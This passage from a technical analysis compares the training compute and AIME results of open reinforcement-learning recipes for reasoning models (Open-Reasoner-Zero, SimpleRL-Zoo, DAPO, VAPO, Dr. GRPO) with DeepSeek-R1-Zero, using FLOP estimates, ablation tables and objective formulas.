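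This count assumes that a DeepSeek step is one update on 512 responses, which the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* confirms. If a step were a full round, Open-Reasoner-Zero would have used about an eighth as many responses as DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues could not have made the comparison from DeepSeek's January 2025 paper, which omitted the batch size. The length of DeepSeek's run is still uncertain because the figure is only "over 10,000" steps, but the run would have needed 19,200 steps to match Open-Reasoner-Zero's total.

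The gap in FLOP is probably wider, because of the value model. If responses averaged 4,000 tokens in both runs, Open-Reasoner-Zero used

9.8 × 10⁶ × 4,000 × (32 × 10⁹) × 16 ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP

At 10 operations per parameter per token, including the reference model, DeepSeek's run used about 6.6 × 10²¹ operations, a third as many as Open-Reasoner-Zero's. This comparison rests on the weak assumption that responses in the two runs were equally long on average. Neither group reports a mean length for the whole run, and if Open-Reasoner-Zero's responses were less than a third as long as DeepSeek's, its run would have used less compute. DeepSeek also spent part of its run on programming and science questions, which may have helped less on AIME.

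An earlier version of the claim looks better by this measure. Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) reported in the project's first write-up, from February, that their model beat DeepSeek's on GPQA Diamond with a thirtieth of the steps. That would be about 330 steps and, if each batch already had 8,192 responses, about 2.7 million responses, roughly half of DeepSeek's total. If the responses were equally long, though, the value model's extra compute would offset most of that reduction. The comparison is also between a point partway through one run and the end of another, and DeepSeek's model may have reached the same score well before its run ended.

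A larger batch can help a model improve more per step without reducing the compute it needs to learn. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the base model Mistral-Small-24B. After 100 steps, training with 32 responses per question gave an average score about 6 points higher than training with 8, but it used four times as many responses.

The Open-Reasoner-Zero code page gives launch instructions for the 32B run on 16 machines, or 128 GPUs at eight per machine. It doesn't give the training time, so the run's GPU-hours can't be calculated from it.

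### SimpleRL-Zoo: ten base models

SimpleRL-Zoo worked at a much smaller scale than Open-Reasoner-Zero. Zeng and colleagues trained each model on about 8,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They used GRPO with a reward based only on correctness, kept the settings nearly the same for every model, and capped responses at 8,192 tokens. Each round used 1,024 questions with 8 responses per question, for a total of 8,192 responses.

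The project's code page, *simpleRL reason*, lists the hardware and training times. Training the 7B and 14B models for about 100 steps took 15 hours on 16 H100s, or 240 GPU-hours. The 32B models took 1.5 days on 64 H100s, or about 2,300 GPU-hours. If each step was a full round, 100 steps produced about 820,000 responses.

The table gives scores before and after training. The AIME scores average 32 responses per question, and the last column averages six mathematics tests. "Easy" covers GSM8K and MATH level 1, "medium" covers MATH levels 1 to 4, and "hard" covers MATH levels 3 to 5.

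| Base model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 0.0 → 0.2 | 5.3 → 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | 0.2 → 0.2 | 10.6 → 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy | 0.0 → 0.6 | 11.3 → 29.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Hard | 0.5 → 13.1 | 27.6 → 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Medium | 0.3 → 0.7 | 12.1 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hard | 0.1 → 4.2 | 18.5 → 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | 0.3 → 15.6 | 40.3 → 55.2 |
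| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard | 8.6 → 24.0 | 37.2 → 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hard | 3.4 → 14.2 | 43.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hard | 4.5 → 27.2 | 45.9 → 61.9 |

None of the ten models reached o1-preview's 44.6%. Zeng and colleagues also report AIME scores from a single evaluation run, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 40.0%, compared with its 32-response average of 24.0%. The higher score would suggest that 240 GPU-hours of training had nearly closed the gap with o1-preview. *DeepMath-103K* (2025) retested the trained model and also got 24.0%. The paper's own model, trained from the same base on a larger and harder set of problems, scored 34.2%.

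SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero share four starting models, which allows a rough comparison of SimpleRL-Zoo's short runs with Open-Reasoner-Zero's longer ones. The two smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed below 5% on AIME with both recipes. From Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleRL-Zoo reached 15.6% on AIME and Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 17.9%. If the longer run lasted about 1,000 steps, it used ten times as many responses and scored about two points higher. From Qwen2.5-32B, SimpleRL-Zoo reached 27.2% and Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.1%, so the larger model seems to have benefited much more from the longer recipe. The two projects also used different algorithms and training problems, so the number of responses may not explain the whole difference.

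### Qwen and the other families

Average scores rose by 9 to 22 points in the Qwen family and by 11 to 22 points in the others, so the recipe also worked outside Qwen. The families differed more on AIME, where Qwen2.5-7B gained 15 points and the three non-Qwen models of similar size gained almost nothing. Those three had trained on easier problems, but harder ones might not have helped. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the hard set, it rarely produced a correct answer to learn from, and its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B did best when trained on the hard set and worst when trained on the easy one.

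A strict format rule also hurt the weaker models more. When the team gave −1 to any response without a boxed answer, training collapsed on Llama-3.1-8B, which had trouble following the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B followed the rule from the start but still did worse later in training than it did without the rule.

The model families also differed in how their reasoning changed. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify behaviors such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. In Mistral-Small-24B, these behaviors were almost absent before reinforcement learning and appeared in about half of responses afterward. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B already showed them beforehand, and the rates barely changed. The team attributes their early presence to synthetic data in Qwen's pre-training. A result achieved with little compute on Qwen may therefore depend on behaviors that another base model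 would first have to learn.

Fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on ordinary instructions before reinforcement learning lowered its final score. Without fine-tuning, the model finished reinforcement learning with an average of 49.6 across six tests. The average fell to 48.2 with 10 steps of fine-tuning, 38.9 with 200 and 34.0 with 4,000. Fine-tuning on short worked mathematics solutions raised the starting score but also lowered the final one.

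## DAPO: a higher score in half the update steps

Open-Reasoner-Zero matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run by switching from GRPO to PPO. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) from ByteDance and Tsinghua University kept GRPO and tried to fix it. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO, and the model stalled at 30% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47%. They blamed a loss of variety in the model's responses, noisy rewards and unstable training, and suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper. After they made four changes to the algorithm, the model reached 50% in what they describe as half of DeepSeek's training steps.

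The team named the result Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, or DAPO. Its objective is

J = (1/Σᵢ Lᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε⁻, 1 + ε⁺)Aᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the length of response i in tokens and ρᵢₜ is the probability ratio for its token t. The formula applies only to questions with at least one correct and one wrong response. The KL penalty is gone, because the team expected a reasoning model to move a long way from its starting point. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, which gives the same advantages as 1 and 0 once GRPO has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation.

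### Separate clipping limits

The usual limit of 0.2, which allows a token's probability to rise by 20% per generation round, restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the cap would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never applies. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. In the team's training, the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

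Rare tokens matter because they can lead to unusual responses. If training can easily raise the probability of common tokens but not of rare ones, the responses to a question become nearly identical. The team saw this as a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. GRPO then has few score differences to learn from, since 16 near-copies of one response usually get the same score.

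DAPO raises the upper limit, ε⁺, to 0.28 and leaves the lower one, ε⁻, at 0.2. The rare token can now rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one generation round. The limit resets each round, so small differences compound. If the limits held exactly, a token would need at least 22 rounds to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 at 20% per round, and at least 16 at 28%. The team kept the lower limit tight so that training would not push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

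DeepSeek may never have had this problem, if its 32B run used a limit as loose as 10, the value it later disclosed for one stage of DeepSeek-R1.

### Dynamic sampling

The share of questions that the model answered correctly 16 times out of 16 grew throughout training, so each batch contained fewer useful questions and the updates became noisier. DAPO therefore generates responses to extra questions, discards any question whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and continues until it has 512 questions with mixed results.

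If the model's chance of answering a question correctly is p, the chance of getting a mixed group of 16 is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that 16 responses include both right and wrong answers is almost 100% at p = 0.5, 81% at p = 0.9 and 15% at p = 0.99. The better the model gets at its training questions, the more responses the program has to discard to fill a batch.

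### Token-level loss

GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. According to *DAPO*, the model therefore learns too little from good long reasoning, and training hardly penalises long stretches of gibberish or repetition. In the team's runs, response length and entropy then grew unhealthily.

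DAPO divides by the total number of tokens instead, so every token counts equally and the 10,000-token response has ten times the total weight of the shorter one.

### The penalty for overlong answers

Every run needs a maximum response length. When a response reaches it, the program cuts the response off and marks it wrong, even if the reasoning was sound and the model was about to finish. The team first tried leaving these responses out of the update altogether, which it calls overlong filtering. It then introduced a penalty that grows gradually with length L:

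- 0 up to 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − L)/4,096 from there to 20,480 tokens
- −1 beyond that

The program adds this penalty to the score for correctness. A correct response of 18,432 tokens gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct response just under the length limit gets about 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

The team also prepared 17,000 mathematics questions, using a language model to rewrite them so that their answers are whole numbers, which are easy to mark. For example, a question whose answer was 11 − 2√6 now gives the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. The resulting questions are more like AIME's than the training data for DeepSeek's 32B run, which also included code and science.

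### What each change contributed

The team added its changes one at a time and reported the AIME 2024 score after each. It later published reproduction runs in the documentation of verl, the open-source training library behind DAPO. verl's *Recipe* (2025) gives scores for three of the configurations:

| Configuration | Paper | Reproduction on verl |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | – |
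| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 | – |
| + length penalty | 41 | 44 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 50 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | 52 |

Each difference in the paper's column shows only what a change added to the changes already in place, so the eight points for dynamic sampling and the one point for token-level loss don't measure what each would add on its own. The gains could differ if the five changes were added in another order, and the team tested only one of the 120 possible orders. Overlong filtering and the length penalty both deal with responses that run too long, so whichever is added first will probably account for most of their combined gain. Other changes may work only in combination. Dynamic sampling, for example, may depend on the higher clipping limit to keep the responses varied enough for mixed groups, and because it was added last, its eight points include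 any such joint effect.

The column is not strictly cumulative either. According to verl's documentation, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, omitted overlong filtering because it overlapped with the length penalty. The reproductions also omit it.

In the reproductions, the gains are split quite differently, with token-level loss adding six points and dynamic sampling only two, less than one AIME question. The 44% run used different GPUs and an older software version, which could account for some of the six points. The other two runs used the same hardware and software, so the two-point difference between them is the cleaner comparison. The paper's 50% came from yet another version of the software, an internal verl with heavy engineering changes, according to the project's code page (ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua AIR, *DAPO*, 2025).

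### Half the steps, counted in responses

In each generation round, DAPO generated 16 responses to each of 512 questions, then split the 8,192 responses into 16 updates of 512. DeepSeek's 32B run happened to use the same round and batch sizes, although DeepSeek had not yet published them. Unlike the comparison with Open-Reasoner-Zero, this one therefore compares steps of equal size. DAPO's approximately 5,000 updates used 2.6 million responses, half of DeepSeek's 5.1 million or more, and made roughly nine passes through the 17,000 questions.

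Those 2.6 million are only the responses the program kept. In verl's published configuration, the program generates responses to 1,536 questions at a time to fill the 512 places in each round. It discards the surplus if more than 512 questions give mixed results, and generates responses to another 1,536 if fewer do. Each round therefore takes at least 24,576 responses. If the original run used the same setting, it generated at least 7.7 million responses, about 50% more than the minimum for DeepSeek's run.

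Other groups report similar or higher ratios. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), on a model for Chinese school mathematics, puts the extra generation at up to three to nine times per batch. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives five sampling steps per learning step as an example, and warns that published step counts for dynamic sampling include only the learning steps.

In FLOP the discarded responses matter less, at 2 operations per parameter and token instead of 8. With two discarded for each one kept, that makes 12 operations per kept response. If the mean length was again 4,000 tokens, DAPO used

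2.56 × 10⁶ × 4,000 × (32 × 10⁹) × 12 ≈ 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

compared with about 6.6 × 10²¹ for DeepSeek's run. That is about 40% less compute, not 50%. The saving would disappear if the program generated seven responses for each one it kept, which is within the range that *Confucius3-Math* reports. Response length could also shift the result in either direction. DAPO's limit of 20,480 tokens was lower than DeepSeek's 32,768, but a limit says little about the mean.

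### The discarded responses in wall-clock time

*DAPO* reports that dynamic sampling had little effect on total training time. GPUs that would otherwise sit idle while the slowest response in the round finishes can generate extra responses, adding almost no time. The model also needed fewer steps to reach a given score.

This depends on having idle GPUs. According to ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua AIR's project page, *DAPO*, DAPO trained on 128 H20s. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) timed GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four A40s. Above a certain batch size, generation time rose in proportion to the number of responses, and generation took at least half of the total training time.

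Wei and Huang (2026), in *MMR-GRPO*, ran DAPO with and without dynamic sampling on two H100s, starting from three of DeepSeek's distilled models. They recorded the step at which each run had its best average score on five mathematics tests:

| Model size | Dynamic sampling | Best average score | Steps | Seconds per step | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Yes | 55.6 | 110 | 836 | 25.5 |
| 1.5B | No | 55.5 | 200 | 161 | 8.9 |
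| 7B | Yes | 70.0 | 90 | 1,326 | 33.2 |
| 7B | No | 70.1 | 200 | 291 | 16.2 |
| 8B | Yes | 65.3 | 160 | 2,109 | 93.8 |
| 8B | No | 64.5 | 250 | 331 | 23.0 |

Dynamic sampling cut the number of steps by 36% to 55%, but each step took roughly five to six times as long. The runs that used it therefore needed two to four times as many hours to reach nearly the same score.

Wei and Huang's setup is close to a worst case for dynamic sampling, because two GPUs leave little idle capacity and they generated only six responses per question. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time gives a mixed group of six 47% of the time, compared with 81% for a group of 16, so more of the smaller groups are wasted. Wei and Huang were also promoting an alternative, which gives less credit to correct responses that resemble one another. At the other end of the range, Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis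 and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, measured just over 25% extra time per step with eight responses per question and found that scores did not reliably improve.

Counting every generated response avoids the problem of idle GPUs. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for four models of 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, each with a small and a large group size. Its GRPO baseline already had DAPO's clipping limits and no KL penalty, so the comparison mostly isolates dynamic sampling. In six of the eight settings, DAPO needed between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many responses as GRPO to reach the target score. The largest gap was 42.0 million responses against 16.0 million. In the other two, DAPO never reached the target. The comparison favors GRPO, because the target was usually GRPO's own best score, which it was certain to reach.

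DAPO and GRPO are closer when compared in FLOP. DAPO trained on a third of the responses it generated in these tests, so at equal lengths its average generated response took half as many operations as one of GRPO's. The ratio of DAPO's responses to GRPO's was 1.2 to 2.6, which makes the ratio in FLOP 0.6 to 1.3. Dynamic sampling seems to take roughly the same amount of arithmetic but more GPU time, because generating text uses the chips so inefficiently.

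Some of the waste is avoidable. Kim and colleagues first generate a quarter of the responses to each question (half, when the group is small), drop the questions that look too easy or too hard, and generate the rest only for those that remain. GRPO needed up to 1.9 times as many responses as this method, and DAPO up to 4 times as many. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions before generating any responses, using each question's earlier results to predict whether the model will now get it right only some of the time. This matched or beat dynamic sampling with far fewer responses.

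*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises a separate objection, that dynamic sampling teaches the model to avoid wrong responses to hard questions more than to repeat correct ones. Suppose the model gets a question right 1% of the time. Only 14% of its wrong responses are in mixed groups of 16, and the rest have zero advantage. Removing the all-wrong groups makes the average penalty for a wrong response about seven times as large, but barely changes the average reward for a correct response, because nearly all correct responses are already in mixed groups. The calculation is right, but it is less clear that the effect matters, because the advantages in each remaining group still add up to zero, so filtering increases the total reward and the total penalty by the same factor.

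### No compute ratio against plain GRPO

ByteDance's plain GRPO run never reached 47%, so its compute can't be compared with DAPO's at that score. Compared with this baseline, DAPO raised the ceiling, the score a recipe approaches however long it trains. The two could be compared at 30%, but that is far below o1-preview's 45%, and no one was trying to match a score that low.

The half-the-steps claim instead compares DAPO with DeepSeek's run, which also used GRPO. That run reached 47% from the same base model, so GRPO can score higher than it did in ByteDance's version. Some of the gain from 30% to 50% may therefore have come from making up for settings that DeepSeek had found but not disclosed. The 20-point improvement and the halving of steps are measured against different runs, so combining them would be a mistake.

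The figure of half the update steps is approximate. DAPO passed DeepSeek's score of 47% before it reached 50%, so it matched that score in somewhat fewer than its full 5,000 updates. DeepSeek's model may also have reached 47% well before its run ended.

### VAPO: the same base model with a value model

Four weeks after DAPO, ByteDance published *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a recipe that went back to PPO. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B with a value model and reached 60.4% on AIME 2024 within 5,000 updates. They repeated the run three times and got 60% to 61% each time. They used the same round and batch sizes as DAPO.

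Plain PPO had scored only 5%. Its value model failed to learn, and the language model began answering without reasoning. The VAPO team had initialised the value model from a reward model, which is trained to score finished answers and gives misleading estimates for partial ones. The team therefore trained the value model alone for 50 steps before training the language model.

The team also changed λ, the setting that controls how far the final score reaches back through a response. Open-Reasoner-Zero had set it to 1 throughout. VAPO uses 1 to train the value model, but for the language model it uses

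λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × L)

which gives 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The final score then has a strong direct effect on roughly the last twentieth of a response, whatever its length. The earlier tokens still depend on the value model's estimates, which helps explain why the recipe fails without a good value model.

Instead of adding changes in sequence, the team removed each of its seven changes from the finished recipe:

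| Change removed | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Training the value model first | 11 |
| Separate λ for the two models | 33 |
| λ that depends on response length | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Token-level loss | 53 |
| Extra training on correct responses | 54 |
| 16 responses per question instead of one | 55 |

The higher clipping limit added two points in DAPO's sequence but is worth 14 here, and token-level loss is worth seven points instead of one. These numbers aren't separate contributions either. The seven drops in score add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55 points the changes gained together, because several of the changes are useless without the others.

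*VAPO* reports that its model matched DAPO's score of 50% in 60% of the steps, or about 3,000 updates on 1.5 million responses. Dynamic sampling is not among VAPO's seven changes, so the model presumably trained on nearly every response it generated. If so, VAPO needed about a fifth of the 7.7 million responses that DAPO generated under the published configuration.

The value model's compute offsets most of this saving in FLOP. If the value model is as large as the language model and response lengths were equal, VAPO needed about 80% of DAPO's compute to reach a score of 50%. But VAPO's responses grew longer than DAPO's during training, which could cancel the remaining 20% saving. The estimate also excludes the 50 preparation steps and reward model training.

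## Dr. GRPO: a 7B model trained in 216 GPU-hours

DAPO's token-level loss corrected a side effect of the way GRPO averages over responses. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, also from March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced that side effect and a second one to separate divisions in the GRPO formula. The group, from Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore, removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight A100s, or 216 GPU-hours, and reported 43.3% on AIME 2024, just below o1-preview's 44.6%. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, but the new algorithm probably explains little of the difference in compute.

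### The length bias

GRPO divides by response length, so at the first update after a generation round, each token has a weight of A/L, where A is the advantage and L is the response length in tokens.

Suppose four of eight responses to a question are correct, so each wrong one has an advantage of −1. If one wrong response has 1,000 tokens and another has 4,000, each token in the first gets −1/1,000 = −0.001, and each token in the second gets −1/4,000 = −0.00025. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so training acts as if the two whole responses had scored −0.001 and −0.00025. The longer response gets a quarter of the penalty, although both are equally wrong. Among correct responses, the same division favors short ones, with +0.001 per token for a 1,000-token response and +0.00025 for a 4,000-token response.

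These two effects oppose each other. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), responses should therefore get shorter when the model is mostly right and longer when it is mostly wrong. The paper argues that the overall effect is small in GRPO because correct and wrong responses roughly balance within each step. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

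DAPO's token-level loss gives the two wrong responses above the same penalty per token. But if the code divides by each question's total token count, as in the published formula, a token still counts for less on questions that draw long responses. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant.

Liu and colleagues found the same bias in five open-source implementations of PPO, including those of Open-Reasoner-Zero and of Zeng and colleagues' first run. All five divide by response length, although PPO's formula does not. Liu and colleagues suspect this habit came from pre-training, where the division does no harm because every block of text has the same length. Some of the growth in Open-Reasoner-Zero's responses may therefore come from this bias.

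### The difficulty bias

The second division, by the standard deviation of the group's scores, changes how much each question counts. The table works this out for groups of eight:

| | One of eight correct | Four of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.331 | 0.5 |
| GRPO advantages (correct, wrong) | +2.65, −0.38 | +1, −1 |
| Dr. GRPO advantages (correct, wrong) | +0.875, −0.125 | +0.5, −0.5 |
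| Total size of the eight advantages, GRPO | 5.3 | 8 |
| Total size of the eight advantages, Dr. GRPO | 1.75 | 4 |

The division multiplies every advantage in the first group by 3 and every advantage in the second by 2, which increases the harder question's weight by 50% relative to the other. A question with seven of eight answers correct gets the same increase.

When GRPO samples eight responses to a question and only one is correct, that response gets a very large advantage, but an evenly split group still has the larger total absolute advantage, 8 against 5.3. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, therefore overstates the difference when it describes GRPO's training signal as strongest on nearly decided questions and almost absent on evenly split ones. Dr. GRPO further increases the relative weight of evenly split groups.

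*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact form for large groups. If p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of p over the questions, while GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p. The slope of that second function is

1/√(p(1 − p))

which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. GRPO thus treats a small improvement on a question that the model almost never solves as worth five times the same improvement on an even one. For anyone who wants the highest average accuracy, that is a bias. Someone who mainly wants progress on the hardest questions might prefer it.

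*DisCO* (2025) argues that Dr. GRPO also has a difficulty bias, because it still weights questions by p(1 − p). The last row of the table shows this weighting, with 1.75 and 4 in the same ratio as 0.109 and 0.25. But the weighting follows directly from maximizing average accuracy, so it is a bias only if the goal is something else.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes a case for keeping the division, arguing that it acts as an automatic step size. When a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a question, its expected score curves less as the parameters change, so a larger step is safe. In the paper's tests on GSM8K and MATH, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mainly in the middle of training, but made no measurable difference at 7 billion. *Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, also reports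 that the division made no significant difference to scores or response length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found only a marginal advantage for dividing by the spread of a whole batch.

### The corrected objective and its effect

With both divisions gone, the objective is

J = (1/G) Σᵢ Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ), where Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the group's scores

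In the code, Liu and colleagues divide the sum over tokens by a fixed number, such as the maximum response length. With a maximum of 4,000, every token in the two wrong responses above gets −0.5/4,000 = −0.000125. Liu and colleagues also leave out the KL penalty, arguing that a rule-based reward stays accurate however much training changes the model.

Dr. GRPO is close to an older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. If one response in eight is correct, the older method gives it an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, while Dr. GRPO gives it 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. All eight advantages differ by the same factor of 8/7, which amounts to a slightly different learning rate.

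Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, training on MATH questions and evaluating on five mathematics tests. With both algorithms, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Wrong responses on the tests were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. A second comparison, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, showed a similar difference in length. The paper presents these results as curves and gives no percentage for the tokens saved.

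Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the comparison does not separate their effects. *Magistral*'s result suggests that the division by length is the one that affects response length here, since removing only the other division left response length unchanged.

It is less clear whether the bias also explains R1-Zero's long responses. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions and measured average response length. Correct responses averaged 621 characters before training and 4,965 after it, while wrong ones went from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold. If the bias had caused much of that growth, wrong responses would probably have grown faster. The comparison is rough, though, because it leaves out responses that hit the length limit, and the questions R1-Zero still got wrong were probably harder.

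### What shorter responses save

A run's FLOP are proportional to the mean response length, so shorter responses reduce the total even if the number of update steps stays the same. A chart with steps on the horizontal axis would not show this saving. For example, if half the responses are wrong, and correct ones average 600 tokens and wrong ones 1,200, the mean is 900. If the wrong ones fall to an average of 800 tokens, the mean drops to 700 and the run needs 22% fewer FLOP.

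GPU-hours could fall by more than 22%, because the longest responses, which hold up each round, are often wrong.

How far this carries over to larger runs is uncertain. The example settings Liu and colleagues published for a 1.5B model cap responses at 3,000 tokens, whereas R1-Zero's responses could reach 65,536. A bias that adds a few hundred tokens to a short response might add thousands to a long one, or it might matter less on hard problems that need long reasoning.

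### The 216-GPU-hour recipe

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO on MATH problems from levels 3 to 5. They named the resulting model Oat-Zero-7B, after their training software. It solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 (43.3%).

That score comes from greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable next token, so each problem gets one answer. A single set of answers can score far from the average, as happened with SimpleRL-Zoo's model from the same base. Averaged over ten evaluation runs, Oat-Zero-7B scores about 28%, or eight to nine problems, well below o1-preview's 44.6% on the same measure.

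The paper's other results also make AIME look like an outlier:

| Model, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | Average of the other four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-7B | 43.3 | 53.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zero-7B | 26.7 | 51.6 |
| PRIME-Zero-7B | 16.7 | 55.9 |

Zeng and colleagues' first run produced SimpleRL-Zero-7B. Oat-Zero-7B solved five more AIME problems than that model but scored only about two points higher on the other four tests, where PRIME-Zero-7B scored higher than both.

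Liu and colleagues limited responses to 3,000 tokens in the evaluation because Qwen2.5-Math can handle only about 4,000 tokens of text. The limit penalizes models that reason at length. DeepSeek's 7B distilled model scored 10.0% on AIME with the 3,000-token limit and 33.3% with an 8,000-token limit. With the longer limit, its average across five tests was 54.7, above Oat-Zero-7B's 51.4. The paper's claim to the best result for a 7B model therefore holds only among models trained by zero RL or when responses are kept short.

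### What the base models could already do

A base model continues text, so evaluators usually wrap a question in a template that makes an answer the natural continuation. The R1 template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who reasons inside tags. The Qwen-Math template asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer, in the format of Qwen's chat models. Liu and colleagues tried both, along with the bare question and the traditional method of showing four worked examples first:

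| Prompt | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, five tests | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 0.0 | 19.7 | 3.3 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Math template | 20.0 | 24.2 | 16.7 | 26.5 |
| Bare question | 16.7 | 33.1 | 20.0 | 38.2 |
| After training (Oat-Zero) | 20.0 | 42.1 | 43.3 | 51.4 |

(The paper prints the 7B model's AIME score for the bare question as 0.2, but the average of 38.2 requires 20.0.)

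The apparent gain from training depends heavily on which prompt the untrained model was given. For the 7B model, the gain is 51 points over the untrained score with the R1 template, 25 over the score with the Qwen-Math template that the recipe used, and 13 over the score with the bare question. The 1.5B model gained nothing on AIME over its untrained score with the Qwen-Math template.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Alibaba pre-trained Qwen2.5-Math on questions joined directly to their answers, so a bare question would be the prompt that best matches its training data. They could not check this because they did not have that data. Leaked test problems could also have raised the scores.

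A badly matched template can also waste training compute. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three templates and four question sets. With a suitable question set, the model reached an average score of about 40% under every template. With the R1 template, it first had to recover abilities that the template had suppressed, and it plateaued lower when the question set was narrow. With the Qwen-Math template, it did best when trained on GSM8K's grade-school problems, which are far easier than the tests. Those problems can hardly have taught the model competition mathematics, so the training probably reinforced reasoning it could already do.

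Experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker starting model, show the same result. Dr. GRPO raised the original model's average score on five tests from 3.3 to 6.8. After additional pre-training on mathematical text, Dr. GRPO raised the average from 6.0 to 14.8. After a further round of pre-training on joined questions and answers, it raised the average from 0.1 to 20.7. Counting only reinforcement-learning compute would leave out both rounds of pre-training.

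DeepSeek's base model also had a head start. DeepSeek had drawn attention to an "aha moment" in R1-Zero's training, when the model began to stop and reconsider its approach. Liu and colleagues found a fair amount of such self-reflection already in DeepSeek-V3-Base, including responses with "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". They counted a question only when both a keyword search and a second language model detected self-reflection in a response. R1-Zero reflected more often, but this did not reliably improve its accuracy. They sampled 100 responses to each question that had prompted reflection, and on nearly half of those questions the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others.

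### Comparing 216 GPU-hours with R1-Zero's 101,000

The larger run used about 470 times as many GPU-hours as the smaller one. But an H800 does about as much work in an hour as an A100 does in three, so the smaller run took the equivalent of about 72 H800-hours, and the ratio is closer to 1,400.

The gap is probably smaller in FLOP. Eight A100s at full rated speed could do 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations in 27 hours, about a fortieth of the 10²² estimated for R1-Zero. At a more realistic 20% of that speed, the run would have used about 5 × 10¹⁹, or a two-hundredth of the R1-Zero estimate.

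Model size accounts for a factor of about five, since R1-Zero activates 37 billion parameters per token and Oat-Zero-7B has 7 billion. Response length accounts for some of the rest. The remaining difference is mostly that Oat-Zero-7B trained on fewer responses, which was enough because it needed a much smaller improvement. It gained seven or eight AIME problems under greedy decoding, while R1-Zero gained about 19 and also learned to answer coding and science questions. Nobody has shown that Dr. GRPO could bring a 7B model to 78% on AIME, however much compute it used.

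The paper also doesn't include a plain GRPO run of the 7B recipe, so readers can't tell how many GPU-hours GRPO would have needed to reach the same score.

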